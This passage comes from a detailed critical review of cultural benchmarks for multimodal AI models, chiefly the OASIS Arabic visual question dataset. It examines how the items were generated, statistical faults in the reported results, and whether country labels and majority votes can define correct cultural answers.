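A model can also choose the right option by guessing or by ruling out the others. In *CVQA*, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average fell from 49.6% to 30% when the prompt no longer listed the options.

Zheng and colleagues tried to identify such answers by checking explanations against the facts needed to answer each question, which the question writers had listed. Three models voted on whether each explanation matched. The researchers call this a test of grounding, meaning whether a correct answer rests on the relevant cultural knowledge or on a shortcut.

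This requirement lowered GPT-4o's average on picture questions from 55.9% to 41.9%, removing a quarter of its correct answers. Gemini lost a fifth. The effect varied by country. GPT-4o lost 40% of its correct answers on India but only about 9% on South Korea.

The paper says that 5% to 20% of the closed models' correct answers have faulty explanations. That range matches the published tables only if it means percentage points of all questions, so the actual share of correct answers is larger than the paper says. For speech, the scores with and without the explanation requirement are identical, probably because of a mistake in the tables, so they don't show whether the requirement has any effect.

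Not every removed answer was a lucky guess. The judges were told to look for complete explanations, so a model could lose credit for omitting a detail it could have supplied. The models also answered before explaining, so a correct explanation might not reflect how a model chose its answer. The scores show that multiple choice alone overstates what these models can explain, but they don't measure precisely how often the models guessed.

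#### Accents as a cultural clue

MMAC-bench also includes English questions spoken in standard and local accents. Gemini did better with the local accent for five of the eight countries, and Qwen2.5-Omni did better for six. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a local accent helps models recall the matching culture.

The differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Gemini's average rose from 50.3% to 50.7%, and Qwen's from 39.2% to 40.1%. Each country score has a standard error of about two points, so a gain in five or six of the eight countries could easily be chance. The accent also always matched the country in the question, so relying on the accent could never lead a model to the wrong customs.

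### Did earlier tests lack the triplet?

Some earlier datasets combined object, question and culture, so Alam and colleagues' argument that earlier resources missed this combination is wrong if they mean that none had it. In 2024, CVQA and CulturalVQA attached a country to every picture and question, and GPT-4 wrote the SEA-VQA questions from a picture, a named culture and a country. BLEnD varied the country systematically, but only in text. BLEnD-Vis later added pictures to those questions but made the country the answer.

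The closest earlier design is Yerukola and colleagues' 2025 gesture test, where the correct verdict on a pictured gesture could change with the named country. But the results are separate percentages for offensive and harmless combinations of gesture and country, so they don't show how often a model judged the same gesture correctly both in a country where it offends and in one where it doesn't.

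The main gap in these picture tests was that they rarely used matched pairs, in which the everyday object and question stay the same, the country and the correct answer change, and the model must get both answers right. Labelling each item with a country is much easier, because the test builder only has to record where the picture came from. A matched pair needs an object that exists in both countries but has different customs around it, as well as people from both countries to supply the answers.

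The claim holds up better for speech. The 2024 picture tests used typed questions, and the spoken questions in MMAC-bench have no pictures. OASIS combines spoken questions with pictures. Alam and colleagues list its four input modes as speech and text, each with and without an image. *Afri-MCQA* also has spoken questions about pictures, in African languages and English.

Adding speech still doesn't test whether a model chooses the right culture. If a photograph of a coffee pot comes from Qatar and the only accepted answer is the Qatari one, a model can succeed by associating that kind of pot with Qatar. To show whether the model takes the host into account, the test would also need to include the same pot and question with a host in Morocco and a different correct answer.

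## How the OASIS dataset was built and what its results show

Whether OASIS can include pairs like the Qatari and Moroccan coffee pots depends on what information the question-writing model had about each picture. Alam and colleagues built most of the dataset with language models and a web search engine, in a sequence of steps they call the EverydayMMQA framework. They gathered pictures by country but didn't give the country to the model that wrote the questions and answers.

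### From topics to photographs

The framework starts from nine broad categories, split into 31 subcategories such as beverages, places of worship, social interaction and air travel. For each of 18 Arab countries, the researchers then gathered pictures in four steps:

1. A language model proposed ten topics per subcategory, or 310 per country. The prompt ruled out generic topics that could apply to any country. People reviewed the 5,580 topics and removed 135.
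2. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the topics into image searches in English and Arabic, imitating the typos, slang and half-finished phrases of real users. Without duplicates, this gave about 6,100 searches per country.
3. GPT-4o scored each search from 1 to 100 for its relevance to the country, and the researchers kept those with at least 80. The cut removed only 11% of the searches and left 97,678.
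4. Google's image search, set to the country in question and to openly licensed pictures, supplied the top 20 to 40 results for each search.

The table shows how many images remained after each later step.

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Image search | 4.3 million |
| Removing repeated web addresses | 2.4 million |
| Downloading, with many dead or slow links | 1.4 million |
| Removing identical and nearly identical pictures | 1.35 million |
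| Keeping only photographs | 1.30 million |
| Writing the questions | 0.92 million |

The last step lost about 380,000 of the photographs, or 29%. The only reason Alam and colleagues give is that some triggered content filters during question writing. If the filters caused most of the loss, they may have disproportionately removed photographs of sensitive subjects, where a wrong answer can often offend.

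The prompts in steps 1 and 3 favour what is distinctive about a country. The scoring prompt tells GPT-4o to reward iconic landmarks and unique features, and its example gives the full 100 points to a search for the Eiffel Tower at sunset. This is sensible for collecting pictures of the Arab world, but it makes matched pairs harder to build, because they need ordinary objects that two countries share and treat differently.

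A picture's country label comes from the search that found it, and no later step checks where it was taken. One item in the records of the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), where the team built the dataset, is filed under Egypt and "social interaction". Its Arabic text describes rural wooden houses and a simple life centred on family and shared work. Egyptian villagers traditionally built with mud brick, so the picture may well come from another country. AlDahoul and Zaki reproduce an even stranger item from the 2026 competition that drew on OASIS, about the wooden barrier between riders in what appears to be a joust.

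### Writing the questions without the country

Once the researchers had the photographs, a language model described each one. A model then wrote four questions about it, with answers and short explanations. One question is open-ended, one is multiple choice with three options, and two are true/false statements, one of them true and the other false. Alam and colleagues express this step as a function, which looks like this in simplified form:

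questions and answers = G(category, subcategory, description, image)

The published prompts match the formula. The model that describes the picture receives the category and subcategory, and the model that writes the questions also receives the description. Neither prompt includes the country, so if Qatari and Moroccan searches had found similar coffee pots, the question-writing model would have had the same kind of information about both. It could still add some local knowledge if it recognised Doha's skyline or read a shop sign. But when a picture contains no such hint, nothing in the process makes the answer specific to Qatar rather than Morocco.

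OASIS attaches a country to each item, but the country doesn't determine which answers are correct. In the formula answer = f(object, question, culture), culture can therefore affect the answer only through what the picture shows.

The prompt also steers the writer towards visible things. It lists 11 kinds of question, including locations, architecture, clothing, food and national symbols. One kind covers cultural significance and heritage, but none covers manners or whether behaviour is acceptable.

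The writer also had to tag each question as needing either outside knowledge or only everyday reasoning. It tagged 50.4% of the multiple-choice questions as needing only everyday reasoning, although Alam and colleagues present multiple choice as their test of cultural knowledge. The open-ended questions suit that purpose better, because it tagged 72.9% of them as needing outside knowledge.

### A juice shop and a clay oven

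One finished item on QCRI's recording platform includes a photograph from Egypt of a vendor handing a customer a glass of juice in a small shop. The photograph is filed under cooking and eating customs. The table paraphrases the item's four questions.

| Type | Question or statement | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What is the shop's main function? | Selling juice and drinks (not repairing appliances or selling clothes) |
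| True/false | The vendor is making juice from oranges. | True |
| True/false | The shop sells electronic devices. | False |
| Open-ended | Which juice is it, and how can you tell? | Orange, because oranges hang in a net above the counter |

Someone from Norway could answer all four from the picture. A question about eating customs might instead ask whether customers pay before they drink, or whether they may take the glass away.

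The open-ended answer is also doubtful. Egyptian juice shops commonly sell sugar-cane juice and several fruit juices, so a net of oranges doesn't prove what is in the glass. An uncertain answer could therefore reflect good knowledge of these shops, but it would lose marks.

The second photograph shows women baking flatbread beside a clay oven. The multiple-choice question asks what the oven is mainly for, and the options are roasting meat, baking bread and boiling water. The English item is reasonable but easy. The translation in QCRI's Arabic version damaged the options. Labels A and C both became "1-", so only the correct option still has a letter. The wrong options also changed from activities to things, "roasted meats" and "boiled water", which no longer fit a question about function. A model could therefore pick the right answer without knowing what a clay oven is.

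Some items require local knowledge. One in the competition set shows a fort and asks whether it is Arad Fort, Riffa Fort or Bahrain Fort. A visitor could not tell from the walls, but the answer is the same whoever asks.

Such questions seem to be a minority. Of the 14 spoken questions that AlDahoul and Zaki reproduce, only one is about which country something belongs to (a traditional soup), and none is about what a person ought to do. AlDahoul and Zaki describe the answers as "visually present within the image itself". Examples chosen for a paper are only a rough guide to a dataset of this size, but these are consistent with the question writer's tags.

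### Translation, voices and quality checks

The 0.92 million pictures have about 3.7 million questions in English. Alam and colleagues machine-translated them all into MSA, Egyptian and Levantine Arabic, bringing the total to 14.8 million question–answer pairs. The Arabic questions are therefore translations of questions a model generated in English, and may differ from what an Egyptian would ask about the same picture.

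For the dialects, the researchers compared direct translation by GPT-4.1 with translation first into MSA and then into the dialect. They scored both methods with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. GPT-4.1 scored higher for Levantine, at 13.8 against 7.7. For Egyptian, translating through MSA had the higher average, 17.8 against 15.8, though each method scored higher on two of the four test sets. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 for both dialects, citing the scores and checks by native speakers.

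A speech synthesiser read the questions aloud in English and MSA, producing about 20,000 hours of audio. People recorded another 141 hours. The dataset has no dialect speech because the team found no reliable synthesiser for it.

The speech tests use a small part of this material, 2,772 recordings in English and 3,216 in MSA. About 79% of the English recordings are for pictures filed under Egypt or Qatar, while none of the MSA recordings are for Egypt. Comparing spoken English with spoken MSA therefore also means comparing different pictures from different countries.

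For quality control, pairs of native Arabic speakers rated the questions, answers and explanations for 3,000 pictures from six countries. Most averages were between 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. Alam and colleagues also report near-perfect agreement between annotators, using this index:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (largest possible variance)

On a five-point scale, the largest possible variance is 4. If two annotators rate an answer 4 and 5, the variance is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the formula, so their agreement is 0.94 or 0.88. The reported human scores of about 0.95 to 0.99 therefore show only that annotators rarely differed by much, which is to be expected when nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale.

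Annotators judged whether the questions and answers were clear and good, and whether the explanations were informative and plausible. The published criteria do not include whether answering required local knowledge or whether the answer would differ elsewhere, so the juice-shop questions would meet them. The annotators' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the questions test local knowledge.

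### Scores without and with the picture

Alam and colleagues set aside 34,930 pictures for testing and gave models the typed questions with and without the pictures. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in percent, first without the picture and then with it. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | English | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82 → 98 | 75 → 96 | 61 → 81 | 71 → 92 |
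| GPT-5 | 80 → 98 | 74 → 97 | 60 → 81 | 70 → 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 → 97 | 74 → 96 | 58 → 81 | 70 → 92 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 70 → 97 | 56 → 91 | 45 → 75 | 55 → 87 |
| Phi-4 | 66 → 86 | 50 → 67 | 39 → 49 | 45 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 67 → 35 | 48 → 39 | 36 → 27 | 44 → 32 |

With the picture, GPT-5 judged 96–99% of the true/false statements correctly in all four varieties. GPT-4.1 rated its open-ended answers on a ten-point scale, and the score for those in English rose from 6.39 to 8.46.

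Alam and colleagues conclude that the picture matters most to performance. They argue that it shows the model what the question refers to and rules out most wrong answers, so the remaining difficulty is writing a faithful reply. This describes the scores fairly, but it explains little about the role of culture. Without the photograph, a model can't tell which shop "What is the shop's main function?" refers to, so any model would do better with the picture, even if the shop were in a culture it knew well. A control that names the object in words is needed to separate the benefit of seeing the object from local knowledge.

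The high scores suggest that the test requires little local knowledge. GPT-4o answered 55.9% of the picture questions correctly on MMAC-bench, whose writers looked for things unique to their own countries. The models and formats differ, but a gap of about 40 points is hard to explain if both tests require similar knowledge.

Alam and colleagues' country-by-country scores for open-ended answers also suggest that the test doesn't rely much on country-specific knowledge. When given the picture, Gemini scored lowest on Egypt in both English and MSA. Egypt is probably the best documented of the 18 countries, so Gemini should have scored higher on it than on Sudan or Yemen if the test relied on such knowledge. A version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B that the team fine-tuned on OASIS had similar scores across countries in English with the picture, from 8.17 for Sudan to 8.36 for Egypt, Morocco and Oman. These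 comparisons correct for the English and MSA headings in the published breakdown, which appear to be swapped because the averages match the paper's main results only the other way round.

Pasa and colleagues also found that accuracy varied little across subjects in the competition items drawn from OASIS. Without training on the data, their 7-billion-parameter model picked the true statement for 94.9% of the English items. Accuracy was 93.1% on religion and 96.8% on objects and clothing, and the differences among the nine subjects were no larger than chance would produce. But the test had only 87 items on religion, so it could have missed a moderate weakness there.

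#### Two results that look like measurement faults

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B did worse on multiple-choice questions when given the pictures. Its English score fell from 67% to 35%, which is about chance. But with the same pictures it judged 97% of both the true and the false statements correctly, so it could evidently process the images. It more likely gave its multiple-choice answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Its score of 27% in Egyptian Arabic, which is below chance, fits this explanation.

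This result contradicts Alam and colleagues' claim of large and consistent gains for all models. So do the scores for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's open-ended answers in English, which were 5.11 without the picture and 5.10 with it.

The Egyptian Arabic results are also odd. The three strongest models all scored exactly 81% on multiple-choice questions in Egyptian and 92% in Levantine, though they scored 96–97% on the same questions and pictures in MSA. Alam and colleagues suggest that models have trouble generating Egyptian. But answering a multiple-choice question requires almost no generation, and the same models got 93–98% of the Egyptian true/false statements right.

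When models from two companies level off at the same score, faulty test items are a more likely cause. Machine translation may have made two options mean the same thing, or left the answer key matching none of them. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B reached only 79% even after fine-tuning on OASIS data that included Egyptian Arabic, as one would expect if the errors follow no pattern a model can learn. Checking whether the strong models all miss the same items would settle the question.

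The open-ended scores also need caution because GPT-4.1 rated the answers, including its own. When the picture was included, its own answers scored highest in every variety, possibly because it gives higher scores to answers in its own style. Gemini got 97% on English multiple choice but only 7.14 out of 10 for its open-ended answers, so the ranking of models could partly reflect such a bias.

### Ninety-two percent without looking

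A model can legitimately score well without the image, because some questions can be answered from general knowledge, such as that clay ovens are used for baking bread. Alam and colleagues attribute the strongest models' scores without images to broad knowledge and educated guessing. They warn that such a model could answer a user confidently without relying on the image.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on about 2.75 million OASIS examples, a fifteenth of the possible total. General knowledge can't explain the results. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy in English.

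| Condition | Multiple choice | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no picture | 67 | 54 | 73 |
| After training, no picture | 92 | 91 | 88 |
| After training, with the picture | 98 | 98 | 99 |

After training, seeing the image raised the model's multiple-choice score by only six points. On true/false questions, the trained model was right about nine times in ten without the image, when guessing would be right about half the time. One such question asks whether "the shop in the image" sells electronic devices, which nobody can know without seeing the image.

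The way models write questions is probably part of the explanation. In the juice-shop item, the correct option is the longest and most specific of the three. The true statement describes a likely detail, and the false one names something from a different kind of shop. A model that writes millions of items will repeat such patterns, and another model trained on those items will learn to spot them.

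Recurring subjects may also have helped the model. The researchers divided the pictures into training and test sets within each subcategory, not by topic, so two photographs of the same fort or dish could end up in different sets unless they were nearly identical. After seeing many questions about clay ovens, the model might expect the answer to be bread, which would be a shallow kind of regional knowledge.

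Repeating the blind test on whole topics kept out of the training data could show whether the model learned about Arab cultures or picked up habits of writing. A score that stayed near 90% would suggest habits of writing. The published results don't include such a test, so the trained model's 98% with the picture isn't good evidence of cultural knowledge.

Even before any training, a model's answers without the picture depended on the language in a way that knowledge doesn't explain. In both QCRI samples, the first statement is true and the second false, which is also the order in the writing prompt. If this holds throughout, GPT-5 accepted 58% of true statements and rejected 84% of false ones in English without the picture, but accepted 82% and rejected only 44% in Egyptian Arabic. It seems to have leaned towards "false" in English and "true" in Egyptian Arabic. Counting only the pictures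 with both statements judged correctly would have exposed this, but Alam and colleagues score the statements separately.

*Once Correct, Still Wrong*, by several of the same researchers, addressed part of the problem by discarding questions that two models could answer without seeing the picture. Its human reviewers also had to mark an answer as incorrect if it relied on knowledge from outside the picture. This rule makes for a better test of seeing, but it also excludes questions like the one about the koi plate, where the answer depends on a fact about Japanese numbers that the picture doesn't contain.

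### Whether pictures put languages and speech on equal terms

Alam and colleagues summarise their findings on the project page by calling images a "modality equalizer". In their reading, an image reduces the disadvantage of Arabic and its dialects and recovers much of the performance a model loses when a question is spoken.

For languages, the claim holds for some models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the English multiple-choice score was than the Arabic ones, first without the picture and then with it.

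| Model | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 → 1 | 20 → 17 | 10 → 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 14 → 6 | 25 → 22 | 15 → 10 |
| Phi-4 | 16 → 19 | 27 → 37 | 21 → 25 |

GPT-5 started at 80% in English, so it could gain at most 20 points there, compared with 26 in MSA. As scores approach 100%, the gap between English and Arabic shrinks whether or not the picture helps Arabic more. Phi-4 was the only model that improved in every variety and still had plenty of room to improve in English, and all three of its gaps grew.

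Pictures didn't remove the language gap in *Afri-MCQA* either. Every question comes with a picture, but the open-weight models still lost most of their accuracy in African languages. Weak Arabic lowers a model's accuracy less in OASIS, because recognising what is in the picture, such as a shop, is often most of what a question requires.

Open-ended answers scored lower when the model received the question as a recording or a transcript instead of the original text. The table shows the size of each drop on the ten-point scale.

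| Model and input | English, no picture | English, picture | MSA, no picture | MSA, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, recording | 1.45 | 0.16 | 2.16 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, recording | 1.08 | −0.81 | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1, transcript | 1.15 | 3.24 | 2.88 | 4.84 |
| GPT-5, transcript | 1.12 | 3.18 | 2.91 | 4.46 |

For the two models that listened directly, adding the picture closed most of the gap between spoken and typed questions, and Qwen did better with English recordings than with text. For the two GPT models, the gap nearly tripled in English when the picture was added. Their scores on typed questions rose by more than two points in English and more than one and a half in MSA, but their scores on transcripts barely rose in English and stayed very low in MSA.

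The results for these two models are the opposite of Alam and colleagues' claim that the picture brings transcripts closer to the original text. Poor transcripts can't be the whole reason, because Gemini also read transcripts, and with the picture its English answers scored 6.29, close to its 6.64 for typed questions. There may have been a problem with the GPT runs, such as the prompt.

The spoken true/false results are even harder to accept. Given the picture and an English recording, Gemini, both Qwen models without fine-tuning and the fine-tuned one correctly rejected between 43% and 45% of the false statements. Given a transcript instead of the recording, they rejected 94–96%. The four models differ greatly in size and ability, so it seems unlikely that a shared weakness would bring their scores within two points of each other. A fault in the recordings, or in how the team matched them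 to the statements, would better explain the results.

Another result also suggests that some recordings may belong to other questions. A small version of the Whisper speech recogniser had a word error rate of 6% on the synthetic English voices but apparently 51% on the human ones (the published table gives 0.51, which the text calls high). Alam and colleagues attribute this to accents and background noise. Both could contribute, but 51% is a lot for short questions that fluent speakers read aloud.

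Taken at face value, the true/false results count against the equaliser claim. Averaged over true and false statements, Gemini was 22 points less accurate with English recordings than with typed text when it had no picture, and about 27 points less accurate when it had one. Later tests of spoken questions by AlDahoul and Zaki provide cleaner evidence. Every system had the picture, and human-recorded questions in MSA still produced lower scores than those in English.

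### Harder items, and a dataset still changing

Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice and true/false questions are too easy for strong models. They recommend using these questions only as a basic check that a model uses the picture, and comparing strong models by their rated open-ended answers. They also want researchers to report how much the picture improves a model's score alongside the score itself, and to test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

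For future tests, they call for harder, visually confusing items, such as images with partly hidden objects. Strong models' scores would then differ again. But hiding half of the juice shop behind a parked van would make the shop harder to see without making the answer depend on knowledge of Egypt.

Descriptions of the dataset have changed since October 2025. Competition papers from late 2026 cite it under a new title, *OASIS: A multilingual and multimodal dataset for culturally grounded spoken visual QA*. ImageEval's organisers say its spoken questions cover Modern Standard, Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. In a May 2026 overview, Alam and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers across 18 countries and recording questions with dialect pronunciation, local words and switches between languages. They list misread dialect terms and speech-recognition errors among the failures they found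 in their tests.

The 2025 version includes the dialects only as machine-translated text, so none of the above describes it. The team had planned to add dialect speech and may have done so since, but the 2025 scores don't measure how models handle spoken dialect.

Larger and more varied recordings would help with the speech step, but the writing prompt would still lack the country. The stored data already include a country for every picture, so adding it to the prompt would be easy. A language model could then answer what a guest should do with the object shown, once for Qatar and once for Morocco, and only the cases where the answers differ would be kept. Because models are often wrong about these customs, someone who knows Qatari and Moroccan households would have to check the answers.

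## Who decides the correct answer

Suppose a test builder asks a woman in Doha what a guest should do with the coffee pot in a photograph, and records her answer as the correct one for Qatar. Her grandmother, or a neighbour of another faith, might have answered differently, and a model that gave their answer would be marked wrong. If her answer repeated a stereotype that outsiders hold about Qataris, the test would reward models for learning it.

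### One country, several customs

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, measured how much regional variation a country label can hide. They put 611 open questions about everyday life to five people in each of five regions of India, and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of its five people agreed. The most common gift to new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, clothes in the east and west, and jewellery with sweets in the centre.

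Their headline figure is that all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of questions, but this counts only the 132 questions on which every region had an official answer (they agreed on 52). The criterion for agreement was strict. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about festive fabrics, though wearing silk would be fine in either region. Other differences were clearly real, such as harvest festival games, which were bull-taming in one region and kite flying in another.

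Dividing the country into regions did not always produce an agreed answer either. With 611 questions in each of five regions, four of the five people agreed in only 1,630 of the 3,055 combinations of question and region, or 53%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from questions that allow many reasonable answers, such as those about common gifts.

Answers also vary with faith, age and setting. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described the egg-breaking contests at Nauroz, a spring festival, in the northern town of Skardu. Another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. An Indian participant recalled that her mother and grandmother covered their heads, but said village women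 no longer did. Another said she would dress differently in her village and in the city, so even one person may not have a single answer.

Test builders know about the problem. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed 57 papers on language technology and culture. In 36% of them, researchers used nationality to distinguish cultures, and in 28%, they admitted that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups.

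Researchers usually defend countries as a workable stand-in for culture, and Yerukola and colleagues argue that they reflect shared history and experience. *Whose Norms?*, a five-country study by Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), provides some evidence for this. People chose between following a local norm and honouring a personal preference, and the country where the scene took place influenced their choices most. The models in the study also responded more to country (a shift of 7.8%) than to age (1%) or gender (0.7%), but that only shows which labels affect model responses. A country label therefore seems good enough for a first guess about a custom, but not for declaring every other answer wrong.

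### What a majority vote keeps

Local people can also check the labels, which is the other part of the defence. The 212 people who checked NormViz-Bench, about 13 per country, first had to match known labels on at least four of five clear-cut pairs. 38.6% of the judgements they then made passed the checks. The other 61.4% does not measure disagreement, because a pair could also fail for other reasons, such as a bad picture.

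Requiring a majority among three people filters out few disputed pictures. With three possible labels, the vote on a picture fails only if all three people choose differently, which would happen just 22% of the time even if the population were split evenly among the labels. If people disagree between only two labels, one always gets a majority.

Take a custom on which 60% of local people give one answer and 40% the other. If three people vote independently, the chance that the minority's answer becomes the official one is

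0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

The table compares this rule with the stricter one that Madhusudan and colleagues used.

| Rule | Majority's answer becomes official | Minority's answer becomes official | Item discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 agree | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 34% | 9% | 58% |

The looser rule keeps every disputed custom but doesn't show that people disagree about it. The stricter rule discards most of them, and about one in five of those that remain would still have the minority's answer as the official one. The resulting test consists largely of customs on which people agree, so it is fairer to mark but shows little about how a model handles the disputed customs that users will also ask about.

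People can agree on an answer without knowing the culture well. Borah and colleagues found that people agreed least when they judged their own country, which the researchers interpret as a sign of real variety within cultures. If they are right, outsiders could agree more than local people do because the outsiders share the same simple picture of the place.

### What a model settles before anyone checks

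When a model helps write the test, it influences the questions before any local person sees them. Models proposed the topics for OASIS and chose which norms NormViz-Bench would show. Yerukola and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce Western or stereotypical defaults, and rely on annotators from each country to catch them.

Annotators who can reject bad items still can't add missing ones. A Sri Lankan participant in workshops run by Qadri and colleagues noticed that the images never showed post offices, railway stations, local food or beaches. Such omissions are visible only across many pictures, and an annotator who judges one pair at a time has no reason to look for them.

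Even *Common to Whom?*, which criticises national labels, took its topics from a list that GPT-4 generated. The researchers chose 39 topics, wrote a few sample questions for each and had GPT-4 write more. GPT-4o first judged whether people's answers matched, and human reviewers then reversed its judgement in 7.6% of cases within a region and in 28.9% of comparisons between regions.

How accurate is a model's picture of a country? Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The participants had rated 150 scenarios, made by placing 15 behaviours, such as laughing or kissing, in 10 situations. Each model estimated the average rating in each society. The researchers measured how far apart the models placed the societies:

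compression = spread of the model's estimates / spread of the survey averages

Spread here is the standard deviation across societies, and a value of 1 would mean the model got the size of the differences right. The four models scored between 0.43 and 0.49, so they made societies look far too alike. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33. None recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, with prompts in either English or Arabic. Most survey participants were students, but asking GPT-5 about students instead of the general population hardly helped.

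Suppose a model drafts matched pairs, such as questions about the same coffee pot in Qatar and Morocco. If it gives both countries the same answer, the pair looks useless and gets dropped before anyone from Qatar or Morocco can object. A safer procedure would also send local people a random sample of the dropped pairs.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was the second-closest match. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, so a model that relies on them to write questions could misrepresent Americans too.

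#### Questions by native speakers

Native speakers wrote all the questions in *Afri-MCQA*. The project team encouraged them to use their own photographs, and each produced 50 trial items before writing the remaining 450 or so. Experienced speakers of each language reviewed the work and discussed problems with the writers, and the team settled any remaining disagreements.

This removes the model's influence on what to photograph and ask, but leaves those choices to very few people. The ten image categories also came from *CVQA*. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) reports that *CVQA* had adapted them from a dataset for general visual questions that was never meant to test culture. So the writers chose their subjects within categories that outsiders had drawn up.

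Native speakers probably write better cultural questions than models do, but the evidence is indirect. In a fair comparison, a model and local writers would write questions about the same photographs, and other local people would choose the questions they want answered without knowing who wrote them.

### Facts, stereotypes and practice

Many anthropologists would object even to a well-run vote among well-chosen people. They study culture as something people do, interpret and argue about, and they doubt that an answer key can capture it. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply this criticism to tests of language models. They fault 16 benchmarks for treating a few annotators as representatives of a group, and only six for treating countries as cultures. They also object to using majority votes as ground truth, because disagreement is part of cultural life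 and a vote treats it as noise.

After reviewing 35 papers, Yadav and colleagues similarly argue that people from the relevant culture should decide what an image means, and that tests should allow for meanings that change over time. *CVQA* includes questions about the name of a Philippine rice cake and when people usually sell it. Yadav and colleagues would also ask who prepares and eats it, whether it has religious meaning, and whether people make it at home or buy it from a stall.

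These questions are better, but most of them still have one answer for the Philippines, so they would not show whether a model adapts to a different culture. The proposal also repeats old habits. Its worked example of symbolism describes a white dove as "universally read" as a sign of peace, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that meaning depends on the viewer.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a system that collects cultural facts from online discussion can learn only stereotypes, in the linguist's sense of traits that people remark on. Such a trait may well be true, as when people say that Midwesterners call fizzy drinks "pop". The bigger problem is that traits nobody remarks on never enter the data. This fits the results from Eriksson and colleagues, in which models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but poorly on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps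 because people write more openly about conduct they find vulgar.

Qadri and colleagues propose "thick" evaluation as an alternative. The term comes from a philosopher's example of a wink, where a thick description includes what the wink meant to the people involved and a thin one only that an eye closed. Besides correctness, participants judged whether anything was missing from an image, whether it fitted their own subculture, whether its parts belonged together and what it implied. One Pakistani participant complained that every man in the pictures had a beard. Any one of those pictures could have been accurate, so the stereotype was visible only when they were viewed together.

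The workshops lasted about four hours each and brought out reasons that a vote would not record, but they produced no answer key. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to scale and that thin tests suit questions such as whether a picture shows the right landmark. The researchers also studied generated images, whereas a guest with a plate of four koi needs advice before the party. Disagreement about some customs doesn't make the settled ones stereotypes.

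Ordinary people don't always share the anthropologists' view of culture, either. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) quotes survey participants' own definitions. An Indonesian answered that "culture is heritage", and a Brazilian described it as a country's tradition, expressed in music, art and customs. These few quotations don't show how common such views are, but test builders who let communities define their own culture will sometimes hear about national traditions.

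### When local people split 60 to 40

Suppose a user photographs a host's hallway and asks, "Should I take my shoes off?" The test builders ask 100 local people, and 60 say yes while 40 say to keep them on unless the host asks. The builders should first find out who gave which answer. If 48 of 50 northerners said yes but only 12 of 50 southerners did, the country has two customs, and the builders should split the item into two, each naming its region. If 30 of 50 said yes in both places, naming the region won't help, and the builders have to look for another factor that explains the split or accept that households differ.

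In that second case, the marks depend on the scoring rule.

| Model's answer | One official answer ("yes") | Either answer accepted | Answer must reflect the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take them off." | Right | Right | Incomplete |
| "Keep them on." | Wrong | Right | Incomplete |
| "Many hosts expect it, but others don't. See what your host is wearing." | Depends on the judge | Right | Right |

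Accepting either answer to a two-option question makes it useless, since a model can no longer get it wrong. Accepting more than one answer works better for open questions, where most possible answers are still wrong. In a human check of *Afri-MCQA*, bilingual speakers could give credit for a valid alternative to the official answer.

The third answer is the most useful to the guest, but a strict judge may mark it down. Madhusudan and colleagues gave half marks to answers with extraneous information. They examined 100 half-mark answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 explained too much. Much of the extra explanation was probably padding, but a judge who compares each answer with a single official one can't easily tell padding from a fair warning that customs vary.

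Test builders can also publish how people's answers split and ask the model to estimate it. If 60% of people would take their shoes off, a model that estimates 95% is off by 35 points, even though it has the majority right. Models seem to be bad at this. Borah and colleagues found that models could match the majority's choice, but the best correlation with the distribution of people's answers was 0.24.

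A model can estimate how local opinion splits without reproducing that split in its answers. If 60% of local people would say "yes", a model that always answers "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen local person 60% of the time. One that answers "yes" at random in 60% of conversations agrees only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and can give two users different advice for no reason. The majority answer isn't always the best advice, either. If wearing shoes indoors would offend some hosts and bare feet would only surprise the rest, taking shoes off could be safer even if only 40% of hosts expected it.

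An answer can also include its scope, such as family homes rather than offices. Zhou and colleagues suggest that test builders likewise name the audience and use their test is meant for, rather than claim to measure cultural competence in general. Software companies do this when they adapt a product for a particular market.

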